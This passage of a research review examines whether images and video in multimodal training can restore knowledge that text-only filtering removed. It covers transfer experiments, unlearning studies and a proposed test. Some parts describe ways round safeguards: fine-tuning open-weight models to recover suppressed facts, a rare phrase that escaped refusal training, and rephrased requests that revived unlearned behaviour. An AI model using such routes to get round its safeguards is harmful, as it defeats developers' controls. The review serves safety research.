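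Late training is probably not the whole explanation. Most of these researchers taught new facts to finished models in a few thousand steps, and a natively multimodal model might connect images and words better if it were trained on the images from the start. But the CLEVR models failed on concepts that appeared throughout their initial training, and the film posters were presumably in ChatGPT-5's pretraining data too. No one has run the jersey experiment on a model trained from scratch. These studies also didn't test the newest training objective, which is to predict the next piece of a document page. Pages that contain both print and drawings might train a model to connect the two, because it would have to move between them.

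### What this implies for procedures

A procedure is harder to recall than a colour or a name because it consists of many facts in a fixed order. If a model needs to recall every step from pictures, moderate losses on each one add up quickly. For example, if it could recall each step in words with a probability of 65 per cent, about the transfer rate in the naming experiment, and the steps were independent, it would get all the steps of an eight-step procedure right only about 3 per cent of the time. The steps in a real procedure are not independent, and a model that knows the general subject may be able to work out some of them.

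The calculation is less comforting if a user needs only one missing step, because a 65 per cent chance of getting it would be high. The risk then depends on whether 65 per cent is realistic for a step that exists only in pictures.

The 20 per cent transfer rate is probably too high, because the names in that experiment were written in the training data and a step shown only in images would not be. The jerseys are a better comparison, and there the model with the highest score in words had a transfer rate of about 7 per cent after correcting for guessing. At a rate of 5 per cent, the middle estimate of the effective dose falls from 51,000 tokens to about 13,000, roughly an eighth of the 100,000 tokens assumed to be enough for a single procedure.

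But a step in a procedure differs from an arbitrary number on a jersey. The step usually has a reason, which a model with knowledge of the subject could use to fill gaps in its recall. The step may also be easier to put into ordinary words. If a video shows someone passing a rope under a loop, a language model has already learned the words "rope", "under" and "loop", and has been trained on many other captions that use them. The colour experiment suggests that such general vocabulary can help a model express something that no caption states about the particular object. Exact quantities, such as a reading on a dial, would probably be the hardest details to recall in words.

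ChatGPT-5's descriptions of film posters were wrong mostly because it invented details, not because it left them out. A model that had learned a procedure from pictures might similarly give fluent instructions with several wrong steps, which a user would need some expertise to notice. These errors would make the answer less useful to a beginner but offer less protection against an expert, who might recognise the one correct detail they lacked.

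Researchers could test these arguments by training models on harmless procedures, such as invented knots or folding patterns, shown only in unlabelled pictures or silent video. The experiments here instead tested single, static attributes, and their only questions about order or arrangement concerned positions in a still image. The case that procedures carry over poorly is therefore an inference from results on simpler facts.

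### Dormant knowledge in open-weight models

A model that scores low on written questions may still have learned the facts. Li and colleagues tried two ways of making such facts easier to recall. For half of the invented people and objects, they added ten written questions and answers about each one's attribute. In a second version, they also added examples in which the model drew the object, described what the drawing showed and then answered. They then tested the models on the other half, whose attributes still appeared only in pictures.

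The table shows the percentage of correct answers in words. Guessing would score about 16 per cent. The first column covers all the facts and the other three cover the half that received no written answers.

| Model | Pictures only | With written practice on other facts | With drawing and written practice | Same model, drawing before it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8.9 | 15.4 | 17.1 | 20.6 |
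| GLM-Omni | 14.6 | 12.6 | 26.9 | 41.1 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 28.6 | 34.9 |

The gains were concentrated in a few kinds of fact. SenseNova-U1's score on shapes rose from 20 to 84 per cent with both kinds of practice. Each kind of fact had only 25 test questions, though, so a single answer was worth 4 points. All three models scored zero on jersey numbers until they were allowed to draw first. GLM-Omni then got 36 per cent right. In these cases the knowledge was already in the model, and practice on unrelated facts of the same kind made it available.

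A developer that serves a model from its own computers can restrict such practice and monitor what the model draws or writes before it answers, but it can do neither once anyone can download the model. Facts that the model can't express at release may therefore still matter.

Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing biology in the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. But if a multimodal model had learned some of that biology from images, training it to describe harmless images might be enough for it to recall part of the biology in words. An attacker would then need less hazardous data, or perhaps none. The experiments by Li and colleagues make this plausible for simple attributes.

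The CLEVR result supports a more limited concern, that earlier training on images would make an attacker's extra training faster. The extra training in that experiment included the missing concept, so an attacker in the same position would still need some hazardous data. The reported gain of 13 to 27 points is an average over the recovery period, so it can't be converted directly into a saving in data or cost.

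Both results also depend on the model having learned the fact well. Each invented attribute appeared in about 25 pictures during brief fine-tuning, and the CLEVR scenes repeatedly showed the same few colours and shapes. A hazardous detail in one or two of a billion images might be learned so weakly that no amount of further training could recover it. An ordinary written exam would not distinguish this from knowledge that the model has but cannot yet put into words. To tell them apart, researchers would have to fine-tune both this model and one that never saw the hazardous images, then compare how fast they improve.

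## Whether training on images changes what a model can do in text

In the transfer experiments, researchers taught models particular facts and then asked for them in words. In several studies from 2026, researchers tested more broadly whether training on images or video changes what a model can do in text. They added images or video to training, kept the amount of text fixed, and tested the models on text alone. Keeping the text fixed let them separate the effect of adding images from the effect of removing text. None of them filtered a technical subject out of the text first, so the results are only indirect evidence on whether unfiltered images and video undermine text-only filtering.

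### Small changes in general language scores

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models from scratch on 520 billion tokens of text, either alone or with about as many tokens of other media. They judged the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. On ordinary web text, adding uncaptioned video did no harm and may have helped slightly. Captioned web images did the most harm, though the effect was small. On a less typical in-house text collection, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone.

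The video result is the closest these studies come to testing silent demonstrations, since the model saw one frame per second and no words. Training on such footage apparently doesn't interfere with the model's language ability. The result doesn't show whether the model learned any facts from the footage, because predicting ordinary web text would rarely require them.

Tong and colleagues suspected that the captions, rather than the images, caused the harm. They measured how much several kinds of caption differed from web text and found that perplexity was worse with the kinds that differed more. This supports the explanation in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* for the slight loss in language scores when researchers added up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images to 50 billion tokens of text. When they added the same amounts of image-generation data instead, language scores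 fluctuated only a little.

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a smaller share of visual data and found no overall loss in language performance. They trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text plus up to 75 billion tokens from captioned images and illustrated documents. On 16 language tests, the largest model averaged 44.8 per cent with text alone, and 45.5, 45.2 and 46.0 per cent with 25, 50 and 75 billion multimodal tokens. Illustrated documents contain more ordinary prose than captions do, which may be why language performance held up better in this study.

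A model's design may also limit how much image training affects its text answers. Each layer has an attention part, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Tong and colleagues normally gave text and visual tokens separate feed-forward parameters, as did *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*. A text-only query then never uses the feed-forward parameters that processed the images, although image training can still affect the answer through the shared attention.

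In one comparison, using separate parameters for text and images lowered text perplexity from 15.9 to 15.1. This gives developers a reason unrelated to safety to choose a design that might also reduce how much of what a model learns from images carries over to text. But Tong and colleagues got even better results by letting the model learn which of many small groups of parameters should process each token, and some of those groups ended up processing both text and images.

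### Pictures with nothing in them

Text scores can change for reasons unrelated to what the images show. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, researchers trained models on equal amounts of text and images, varying the kind of image. Text perplexity worsened by 0.075 with photographs and 0.052 with video, but improved by 0.211 with plain rectangles of a single colour and 0.183 with random noise. A coloured rectangle contains no knowledge about the world, so the improvement must have come from some effect on the training process. A small change in a general language score is therefore a poor measure of what a model has learned from images.

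Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this problem in *More Than Seeing*, a follow-up to the scaling study. They trained two versions of each model on the same text, including all the captions, in the same order. One version received the images, while the other received a fixed, meaningless vector in place of each piece of an image and so had to predict the captions without seeing the images. Any consistent difference between the two versions must come from the content of the images.

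Both papers report the same scores for the model trained with real images, so that model can also be compared with the earlier text-only model. The table gives percentage scores for the largest model size. The average leaves out the earlier study's one spatial test. TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions test factual recall, MBPP+ tests programming, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Text only | Captions with blank images | Captions with real images |
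|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 language tests | 45.4 | 45.8 | 46.3 |
| TriviaQA | 56.1 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| NaturalQuestions | 22.7 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| MBPP+ | 48.7 | 52.1 | 54.2 |
| BBH | 45.0 | 45.0 | 40.8 |

Real images raised the average score by about half a point over blank ones. They made almost no difference to one test of factual recall and raised the other by 1.3 points. The model with real images also averaged roughly 1 to 3 points higher in programming, general understanding and common sense, but scored 4 points lower on BBH. There is no obvious reason for images to help with programming. Each result comes from a single training run, and the blank-image model's MBPP+ score rose from 46.3 to 54.5 between two consecutive checkpoints. Differences of a few points on one test may therefore well be due to chance.

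Prediction error on ordinary text is a steadier measure. Wu and colleagues calculated the relative gap between the two versions at many sizes and stages of training:

gap = (error with blank images − error with real images) / error with real images.

On ordinary text, the gap averaged almost exactly zero and never exceeded 0.13 per cent in either direction. On the text that accompanied images, it grew from about 3 to 8 per cent as the researchers used more computation, increasing by a factor of about 1.8 for each tenfold increase. Larger and longer-trained models thus made better use of accompanying images, but this did not make them better at predicting text in general.

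The comparison also helps explain an earlier result from the scaling study. Wu and colleagues estimated that models trained on the most multimodal data needed about 10 per cent less computation on text to reach a given error on ordinary text, but about 17 per cent more computation in total. Blanking out the images barely changed this error, so the reduction in text computation probably came from the words around the images.

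Together, these results are modest evidence against the idea that images generally teach a model many facts it can use in text. But in both of their studies, Wu and colleagues trained the models only to predict text, which does little to make a model learn information that is in the images but not in the text. The finding may not hold for models that are also trained to predict images.

### Better spatial reasoning

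Image training did seem to improve text-only answers to one kind of question. In the scaling study, Wu and colleagues tested their models on mazes and maps described entirely in words. The largest model scored 36.0 per cent after training on text alone and 41.4 per cent after training with the most multimodal data. At the previous checkpoint, the scores were 40.3 and 44.3 per cent. The model trained with images scored higher both times, but each model's score changed by several points between checkpoints, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

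The comparison with blank images supports the finding. On 15 text-only spatial tests, the largest model scored 44.3 per cent when trained with real images and 39.9 per cent when trained with blank ones. The advantage was smaller at the other five model sizes: 3.6 points at one, about 1.2 at two, and close to zero at two. It was most consistent in tasks that involved locating objects, following routes and planning moves.

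Of these tests, the planning task most resembles a procedure. The model reads a description of some blocks on a table and must list the moves that build a given tower. One illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. The model trained on real images solved 27.6 per cent of the problems, against 21.0 per cent for the one trained on blank images. The model trained on real images more often planned the whole tower instead of stopping partway, but it also made about twice as many illegal moves, such as trying to pick up a block with another on top of it.

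So training on images can change how a model performs on a task without images, even when the only training objective is to predict text. This is evidence against the strongest sceptical view, that nothing a model learns from images is useful in text. But the model learned a general skill, and the prompt supplied all the facts. Nearly every photograph shows objects in some arrangement, so the training data contained a huge number of examples of spatial relations. A technical detail that appears in only one or two diagrams is a very different case. Better spatial reasoning might help a model work out a missing step from what it already knows, but none of these tests measured that.

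### How an average can hide a narrow gain

A developer might see that images left a model's average language score unchanged and conclude that they had not restored any filtered knowledge. That would be a mistake, because a small subject has very little weight in a broad average:

change in average = gain on the subject × the subject's share of the average.

In the scaling study, the score on mazes and maps rose by 5.5 points. Because this was one of 16 equally weighted tests, the gain added only 0.34 points to the average. Readers could not tell from the average alone that spatial reasoning had improved more than most other skills.

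Weapons-relevant biology would have a much smaller share of the average. If it made up 1 per cent of the questions on one of the 16 tests, which is a generous assumption, its share would be 1/1,600. If training on images took the model from getting all of those questions wrong to getting them all right, the average would rise by 100/1,600, or about 0.06 points. The text-only model's average moved by 0.4 points between its last two checkpoints, so a rise that small would go unnoticed.

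Perplexity has the same weakness. If one word in 100,000 of the test text concerned the filtered subject, and training on images lowered the prediction error on those words by one nat, the average error would fall by 0.00001 nats, and a perplexity of 15 would fall to 14.99985.

In the filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, the weak filter lowered the model's score on WMDP-Bio by 9 points but its score on MMLU, the broad test, by only 0.1. If training on images had restored all 9 points, the MMLU score might have risen by only 0.1, so a broad test would barely show that the knowledge had returned.

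Even if these studies had tested the right subject, they would probably have underestimated the effect images could have, because their text was unfiltered. In the colour experiment by Norlund and colleagues, pictures helped much more after the researchers removed the captions that mentioned the colours. The same could be true of technical subjects, so finding no effect with complete text doesn't rule out an effect with filtered text.

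An unchanged average suggests that images do not add much knowledge overall. A broad gain would have been worrying for anyone relying on text filters. But the average doesn't show what happens in one small subject that only the images cover.

### Training on pictures of pages

Training on images of scientific pages had a clearer effect on text answers than training on captioned images did. Zhang and colleagues continued pretraining existing models on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text plus a large collection of scientific PDFs. One version of each model received the PDFs as text that software had extracted from the pages. The other received images of the same pages and learned to predict the features of the next piece of each image. After identical further training, both versions answered the same text-only questions.

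The table gives their percentage scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The first column of scores is for the original model, without the continued pretraining.

| Model | Original | With parsed text | With page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 27.5 | 30.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39.7 | 43.9 | 47.1 |

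Training on page images gave GPQA scores 2.1 to 3.2 points higher than training on parsed text. All four models also did better with page images on each of three other tests, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be chance. The size of the GPQA gain is less certain, because three points is only about six questions and the gain was 1 point in a supplementary comparison.

Page images also need far fewer tokens than parsed text. This gives developers a reason to train on them besides any improvement in scores, so the method could become common.

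The result is evidence that visual training can improve what a model knows in text. It is much weaker evidence that pictures without words can restore filtered knowledge, mainly because scientific pages are full of words. A model that predicts the next piece of a page has to predict print as well as drawings, and it may learn much the same facts from the print as it would from parsed text. Text extraction can also garble equations and tables, so the page images may have conveyed the written content more accurately. The comparison doesn't show how much the models learned from the print and how much from the figures.

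Zhang and colleagues found that the advantage of page images was greatest on test questions rich in figures, equations and tables, and disappeared on questions that were mostly text. But they sorted the test questions this way, not the training pages, so the result doesn't establish that figures in the training pages were responsible. They also describe the tests as multimodal, meaning that the model can look at the figure while it answers. The finding is good evidence that the models got better at reading figures, but it doesn't show that they could recall in words what they had seen in figures during training.

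The two versions also had different training objectives. The experiment with coloured rectangles shows that a visual task can improve text prediction even when the images contain nothing to learn, so some of the gain might come from the task itself. Page images also improved scores on competition mathematics, by nearly 5 points for Llama 3.2 Vision. These problems depend more on reasoning than on facts from scientific papers.

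It is also unclear how much the page images added on their own. After training on parsed text, Qwen3.5 scored 1.6 points below its original GPQA score, so about half of the page images' 3-point advantage consists of avoiding that loss. Both versions were also trained on the 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, which could have raised or lowered their scores. Without a version trained on the ordinary text alone, the comparison shows that page images were better than parsed text, but not how much the images themselves changed the score.

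Even with these reservations, the models most likely learned something from the page images that they could use in words. Changes in their internal representations fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues took 100 pages that were not in the training data and compared a model's representations of each page's image and text. After training on page images, the average similarity rose from 0.63 to 0.91, where 1 means identical in direction. If the drawings on a page became linked to language in the same way as the print, the model might be able to describe what it had learned from them. But the print alone could explain the increase, since the same words appeared in both versions of the page.

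Adding a component that reconstructed each page pixel by pixel brought no clear further benefit, and scores on the text-only tests stayed about the same. This fits the finding that models can learn to draw things they can't describe.

Most importantly for the dispute, the study did not test whether the pages could restore knowledge that filtering had removed. The original models had already learned a great deal of science from unfiltered text, which may have helped them make sense of the figures. A model that had never read about a subject might learn much less from the same pages, or it might gain more because it had more to learn. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether their method would work on photographs or video, where explanatory text is seldom so close to the picture.

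For a developer who filters text, the more immediate risk is text printed on pages in the images. The model could learn hazardous material written out in full there unless the developer also extracts that text and filters it.

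## Requests that include an image or ask for one

A model that fails a text-only query may still help someone who attaches a photograph and asks what went wrong, or who asks for a drawing instead of an explanation. A low score on a written test such as WMDP-Bio therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that unfiltered images restored knowledge that a text filter removed.

Models seem to lose much of what they learn from images when they have to put it into words, and such requests also avoid that step. With a suitable picture, such as the new portrait Wen and colleagues showed their models, the transfer rate in the effective-dose formula could be close to 100 per cent instead of the assumed 20 per cent. The middle estimate would then rise from 51,000 tokens to 256,000, well over the 100,000 assumed to be enough for a single procedure. The higher figure overstates the risk, because a photograph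 mainly helps a model recall what it has seen in similar photographs, and a procedure involves much more than that.

### Recognising, advising and drawing

Suppose a developer has filtered all writing about pottery from a model's training data. A user attaches a photograph of a bowl with fine cracks all over its glaze and asks what went wrong. The model has to recognise the cracks and then answer in words, for example by explaining that the glaze shrank more than the clay as the bowl cooled and that a different glaze would help. Another user might ask the model to draw the inside of a kiln.

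Visual training data could teach a model much of what it needs to recognize the fault. Plenty of photographs show glazed bowls with captions that never mention pottery, and a model can also learn what cracks look like from pictures of windows, paint and dry mud. It would probably not learn that potters call this fault crazing, since the word appears mostly in text that the filter removed. A model may need that name to connect what an image shows with facts from text. Wen and colleagues' models linked a face to a number learned from text, but they had the person's name to connect the two.

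A model could learn little of the advice from visual data alone, because a photograph of cracks doesn't show why they formed. It might notice from many videos that bowls crack more often when people take them out of a hot kiln. To explain the cause, it would have to reason from the remaining text, perhaps on glass or enamel, unless the user supplied the explanation. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models made good use of information missing from their training data when the prompt included it.

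A model trained to generate images could learn to draw a kiln from pictures, as long as some words near the pictures resembled what a user might type. It wouldn't need to be able to describe the kiln, because the user could see the layout in the drawing. But training mostly rewards a drawing for looking like the original, and the thickness of a wall or the position of a small vent may hardly affect the resemblance.

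A test should measure these abilities separately. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports separate scores for image understanding, image memory and text memory. One unlearning method strongly suppressed the unwanted knowledge but caused a large drop in image understanding, even on material the model was supposed to keep. A model can therefore get a question about a photograph wrong either because it lacks the knowledge or because it can't make out what the photograph shows.

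### When the user asks for a picture

Aerni and colleagues tested whether a safeguard trained in text also stops a model from producing images. They used Janus-Pro, which can respond with text or a picture, and chose feet as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. They first fine-tuned the model on 50 photographs so that it would draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten Google results. They then trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet, using 110 such requests, some deliberately misspelt, and 110 harmless ones. They repeated the whole experiment three times.

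On average, the models refused 89 per cent of requests that used the ordinary word but only 24 per cent of those that used the rare phrase. Two of the three models never refused the rare phrase, so the 24 per cent average comes entirely from the third. The models could still draw feet when the researchers forced them to start a picture, so the training had changed when they refused but had not removed the visual concept.

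This was refusal training, not data filtering, and the result may have a simpler explanation than a gap between text and images. The refusal examples never used the rare phrase, and a model might also fail to refuse a synonym it had learned from text.

The first stage is more relevant to the filtering dispute, because a keyword filter for "feet" would miss a photograph captioned only with the rare phrase, and the model learned to draw feet from photographs captioned this way. But Janus-Pro had presumably seen many feet in its original training, so the 50 photographs may have taught it only a new name for something it could already draw.

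Friedrich and colleagues provide a rough comparison of safeguards on text and on images. Their image generator has a text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into vectors. They trained the generator with either CLIP or SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to suppress unsafe concepts, as the encoder. The table shows the percentage of unsafe output with each encoder, with and without the unsafe training images.

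| Text encoder | All training images | Flagged images removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 18.5 | 14.7 |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0 | 9.6 |

The safer encoder, SafeCLIP, lowered unsafe output by 5.5 points without any image filtering. Removing the flagged images lowered it by another 3.4, so the safeguard on text did not make image filtering redundant. However, SafeCLIP is not equivalent to filtered text, and the classifiers did not look for technical knowledge. Pictures of weapons made up 37.5 per cent of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that unsafe images added in the main experiment. Such pictures mostly show what a weapon looks like rather than how to make one.

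Another of their results supports the view that rare images matter less. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of 1 million instead of nearly 8 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent. Diluting hazardous images in a large collection may therefore give some protection. But a developer could easily miss the remaining effect, because only about 1 per cent of the output on ordinary prompts was unsafe, whatever the training data.

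### What unlearning shows about questions with images

Unlearning is the closest tested parallel to text filtering for questions with images. Researchers try to remove knowledge or behaviour using examples in one medium, then test the model in another.

In an early study, *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues suggested that textual unlearning might be enough, because the models they studied convert every input into the language model's vector space before answering. They trained the language-model part of LLaVA-1.5 on text to move it away from harmful answers and towards refusals. The rate of harmful answers to requests that combined images and text fell from 37.5 to 1.8 per cent on one test set and from 75.7 to 7.5 per cent on another. Unlearning with image-and-text examples brought no further benefit and took up to six times as much computation.

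Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested whether unlearning carries over from text to images and from images to text, using three models that connect images to the language model in different ways. Unlearning with text again carried over well, and the models gave harmful answers to less than 0.5 per cent of requests made through images. Unlearning with images carried over less well, and the models gave harmful answers to 13.9, 9.7 and 2.8 per cent of written requests. There were only 72 written requests, so these percentages represent ten, seven and two harmful answers. The researchers call the transfer "asymmetric and incomplete".

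The lowest figure came from InstructBLIP, which compresses each image into 32 tokens, so a model's design may affect how far unlearning carries over. When Balaji and colleagues concentrated the unlearning on the parts of each model that most influenced transfer between media, at most one harmful answer remained. They also found that changing how a request was presented could bring back much of the suppressed behaviour, which suggests that the models still had the knowledge.

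Both studies measured whether models complied with harmful requests, and a model can learn to refuse these without losing any facts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested factual knowledge instead in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, and found that text-only unlearning carried over poorly to questions with images. They chose 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models could identify from either a name or a picture. They wrote one version of each question that named the subject and another that showed a picture instead. The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, for the unlearning method that removed the most knowledge.

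| Examples used for unlearning | Questions in text | Questions with an image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| Text only | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| Text with images | 62.9 | 45.2 |

Text-only unlearning reduced accuracy by 41 per cent on written questions but by only 14 per cent on questions with an image. For example, some versions of the model could no longer give Taylor Swift's birthplace when the question named her, but answered correctly when shown her photograph. Part of the drop on written questions came from unintended damage to the model, since accuracy on facts it was supposed to keep also fell, from 82.3 to 67.4 per cent.

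*Erase Persona, Forget Lore* (2026), a test of unlearning copyrighted characters and logos, found a similar gap. The gap was largest for two methods that had seemed effective on written questions. Two others showed almost no gap, but only because they had removed almost nothing.

The difference between refusing and forgetting doesn't fully explain why Liu and colleagues' results differ from the earlier ones. They also trained models to say "I don't know" about the chosen subjects, which also worked much better on written questions than on questions with images. But refusing to discuss one person is narrower than refusing harmful requests in general, so it may carry over less easily from text to images.

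The medium a model originally learned from may also matter. Liu and colleagues couldn't control this because they used facts that the models already knew. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen and colleagues taught each model the names of invented people from either portraits or descriptions, then tried to remove those names by training the model on different ones. When they did this in the medium the model had learned from, accuracy on the original names fell by similar proportions in both media. When they used the other medium, accuracy fell mainly in that medium.

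This is probably the most useful unlearning result for the dispute over filtering. It suggests that text-only unlearning can remove what a model learned from text, even when the user asks with a photograph, but that a user with a suitable photograph can still retrieve what the model learned from images. The evidence is limited to names and faces, though, and the new names may have hidden the old ones without erasing them.

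A more recent study found that text is often the better medium for unlearning harmful behaviour. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, converted the same unsafe examples into text, images or a combination and used different mixtures to train LLaVA-1.5. They counted how often the model then refused unsafe requests or gave irrelevant answers:

| Unlearning examples | Unsafe requests refused or answered irrelevantly |
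|---|---|
| 1,000 text and 500 combined | 97.5% |
| 1,000 text | 58.8% |
| 500 text and 500 combined | 46.6% |
| 341 image-only | 35.5% |
| 1,000 combined | 35.3% |

The best mixture used the most examples, but it also made the model refuse safe requests or answer them irrelevantly 35 per cent of the time. With 1,000 examples in total, text alone worked better than an even mixture. Yao and colleagues say their findings apply most directly to behaviour that is easy to express in language. They expect identities, types of object and fine visual details may need more visual examples. A step shown only in a silent demonstration would probably belong in this second group.

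### Where the analogy with filtering breaks down

Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, define the goal of unlearning as matching a model retrained without the unwanted data:

unlearned model ≈ model trained on (all data − unwanted data).

Filtering aims to directly produce a model trained without the unwanted data. Sundara Rajan and colleagues similarly use an image generator trained only on permitted images as their standard for safety. But if the unwanted data consists only of text, a model trained without it still learns from every image. Even perfect unlearning of hazardous documents would therefore leave whatever the model had learned from images, just as a text filter would.

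In practice, unlearning often falls short of this goal. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk and Polowczyk (2025) found that image generators could quickly recover some supposedly unlearned concepts. They suggest that these concepts were "merely hidden", while those that took longer to recover had been altered more deeply.

The high scores on questions with images are therefore weak evidence that a text-filtered model would do well on them. Qwen3-VL's training text presumably included where Taylor Swift was born, and her photograph was another way to prompt the model for that fact. If a filter had removed every mention of her birthplace before training, recognising her would not help the model answer unless it had learned her birthplace from an image.

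The encouraging results don't carry over directly to filtering either. Training a model to refuse harmful text requests can make it refuse similar requests with images, but filtering doesn't teach a model to refuse. A filtered model would try to answer a question about a photograph with whatever it knew.

Text filtering also has the disadvantage of acting on only one source of a model's knowledge, whereas developers can try to make a model unlearn a subject whatever medium it learned it from. Developers can use images to test whether unlearning has worked, and those who rely on a text filter have even more reason to include images in their tests.

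### How much recognition helps without explanation

A sceptic could argue that even if unfiltered images teach a model to recognise hazardous things, this doesn't help users much. If a model tells a potter only that a glaze is cracked, the potter learns nothing new. An experienced potter may already know how to fix the fault, but a beginner needs the explanation that the text filter removed from the training data.

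This reply is convincing when the fault is obvious, but less so when an untrained eye would miss it. The beginners in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, had to judge cells by eye, which takes training. A model that could reliably tell a good result from a bad one would let a beginner keep changing things until the model judged the result good, without learning why it was.

To give such feedback, however, the model would need to know which result was good. Unlabelled photographs might teach it that results come in two kinds, but not which kind is good. A caption that clearly described a result as a success could teach it this, but would also make the photograph easier for a text filter to find. The user could instead attach a photograph of a good result and ask the model to compare it with their own, but that requires only a general ability to compare images, which the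 model could learn from harmless data.

The sceptic can similarly argue that, for most procedures, a user with a drawing would still need the text. A picture of a kiln shows how the parts fit together but not how hot to fire the clay or for how long. A drawing could be enough for someone who knew everything except how the parts were arranged, if the model had learned the arrangement correctly.

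## Experiments that would settle the question

Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no study that filtered a technical subject out of the text, trained multimodal models on that text and unfiltered images, and tested their knowledge of the subject. The colour experiment by Norlund and colleagues had roughly this form, but colours are much simpler than a technical subject. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compared models whose training data included a concept in one kind of data, in both or in neither, but its questions about the concept included a picture. A company may have run the full test without publishing it.

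### Five matched models

The proposed design below uses bicycle repair as the forget domain because it is harmless, includes both facts and procedures, and appears in plenty of text and pictures. Car repair could be part of the retain domain. Researchers would train four models that differ in whether the text and the images include bicycle repair, plus a fifth trained without images. The scores in the last column are invented.

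| Model | Text on bicycle repair | Images of bicycle repair | Other images | Score on text-only questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Removed | Kept | Kept | 40% |
| B | Removed | Blanked | Kept | 35% |
| C | Kept | Kept | Kept | 60% |
| D | Kept | Blanked | Kept | 58% |
| E | Removed | Blanked | Blanked | 34% |

Model A is trained as a developer who filters only text would train it, so it sees only the bicycle pictures whose captions passed the filter. For model B, the researchers would keep those captions but replace the pictures with the meaningless vectors that Wu and colleagues used as blank images, so that A and B differ only in the pictures. If the models also learn to generate images, the researchers would have to ignore the models' errors on the blanked ones.

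In terms of these models, the leak fraction is

leak fraction = (A − B) / (C − B).

With the invented scores, this comes to (40 − 35) / (60 − 35), or 20 per cent.

Model D shows how much the pictures add when the text is complete. In the example, they add only 2 points, compared with 5 when the text is filtered. Model E shows whether images in general change the score. Here, harmless images raise it by 1 point, which someone comparing A with E would mistake for leaked knowledge.

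Chen and colleagues use a similar formula, but they measure scores from the guessing rate instead of from a fully filtered model. By their formula, on a four-option test, model A would keep (40 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 43 per cent, of the unfiltered model's above-chance score. Most of that comes from the remaining text, since model B scores 10 points above chance and model A scores 15.

Maiwald and colleagues give an example of why model C matters. Other researchers had improved some abilities of Evo 2, a biology model trained on filtered data, by fine-tuning it on the withheld data. But there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so nobody knows how well the model would have done without filtering.

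The researchers have to find the right pictures before they can blank them. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes a simple filter for objects, which removed an image and its text if the text named the object or if CLIP rated the image as similar enough to "a photo of a" followed by the object's name. The CLIP check was meant to catch mislabelled pictures, such as a zebra captioned as a giraffe. It would probably miss many pictures of a procedure, which may show only hands and a few small parts, so the bicycle test would need a better classifier.

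The language model in that study still recognised the removed objects after training, because the researchers had filtered only the fine-tuning images and text. The direct test therefore has to start from untrained models, or from a language model trained only on filtered text.

If the classifier misses some bicycle pictures, model B will learn from them and the leak fraction will come out too low. For example, if B scored 37 per cent instead of 35, the fraction would be 3/23, or 13 per cent. Friedrich and colleagues checked for the same problem by rebuilding their collection of safe images under stricter definitions and retraining their generator. A second version of model B could provide a similar check.

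### How small a leak the test could detect

Existing results show how easily an experiment could miss a leak. The gap that Chen and colleagues found was only 2.9 points, and they give each score as ±0.4 without defining the ±. If it is a standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, the error on the difference between two such scores is

√(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57 points.

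A leak of 20 per cent would move the score by 0.58 points, about the same as the ± error. If that error is a standard error, an experiment would detect the leak only about one time in six at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the leak would have to be about 55 per cent for an 80 per cent chance of detection. If the ± is a 95 per cent interval, the chance of detecting a 20 per cent leak is about even.

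The true uncertainty may be larger than the reported ±0.4 points. Using a limited set of questions introduces error, and reducing that error to 0.4 points would take about 14,000 questions, but WMDP-Bio has only 1,273. The ± therefore probably measures something else, such as variation between repeated tests of the same model.

A leak is easier to detect when the filter causes a larger drop in accuracy. The strong filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested lowered accuracy across all 1,273 questions from 52.8 to 39.9 per cent, so a 20 per cent leak would restore 2.6 points. But the difference between two models on that many questions has an error of about 1.9 points. On the 868 questions that are harder to guess, the leak would restore only 1.7 points and the error would be 2.3. Comparing the models question by question would reduce these errors somewhat, because both models answer the same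 questions.

Using more questions also helps if the gap is wide enough. In the bicycle example, about 1,500 questions would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 5-point difference between A and B, if the choice of questions were the only source of error. Detecting a difference of 0.58 points would take about 100,000 questions.

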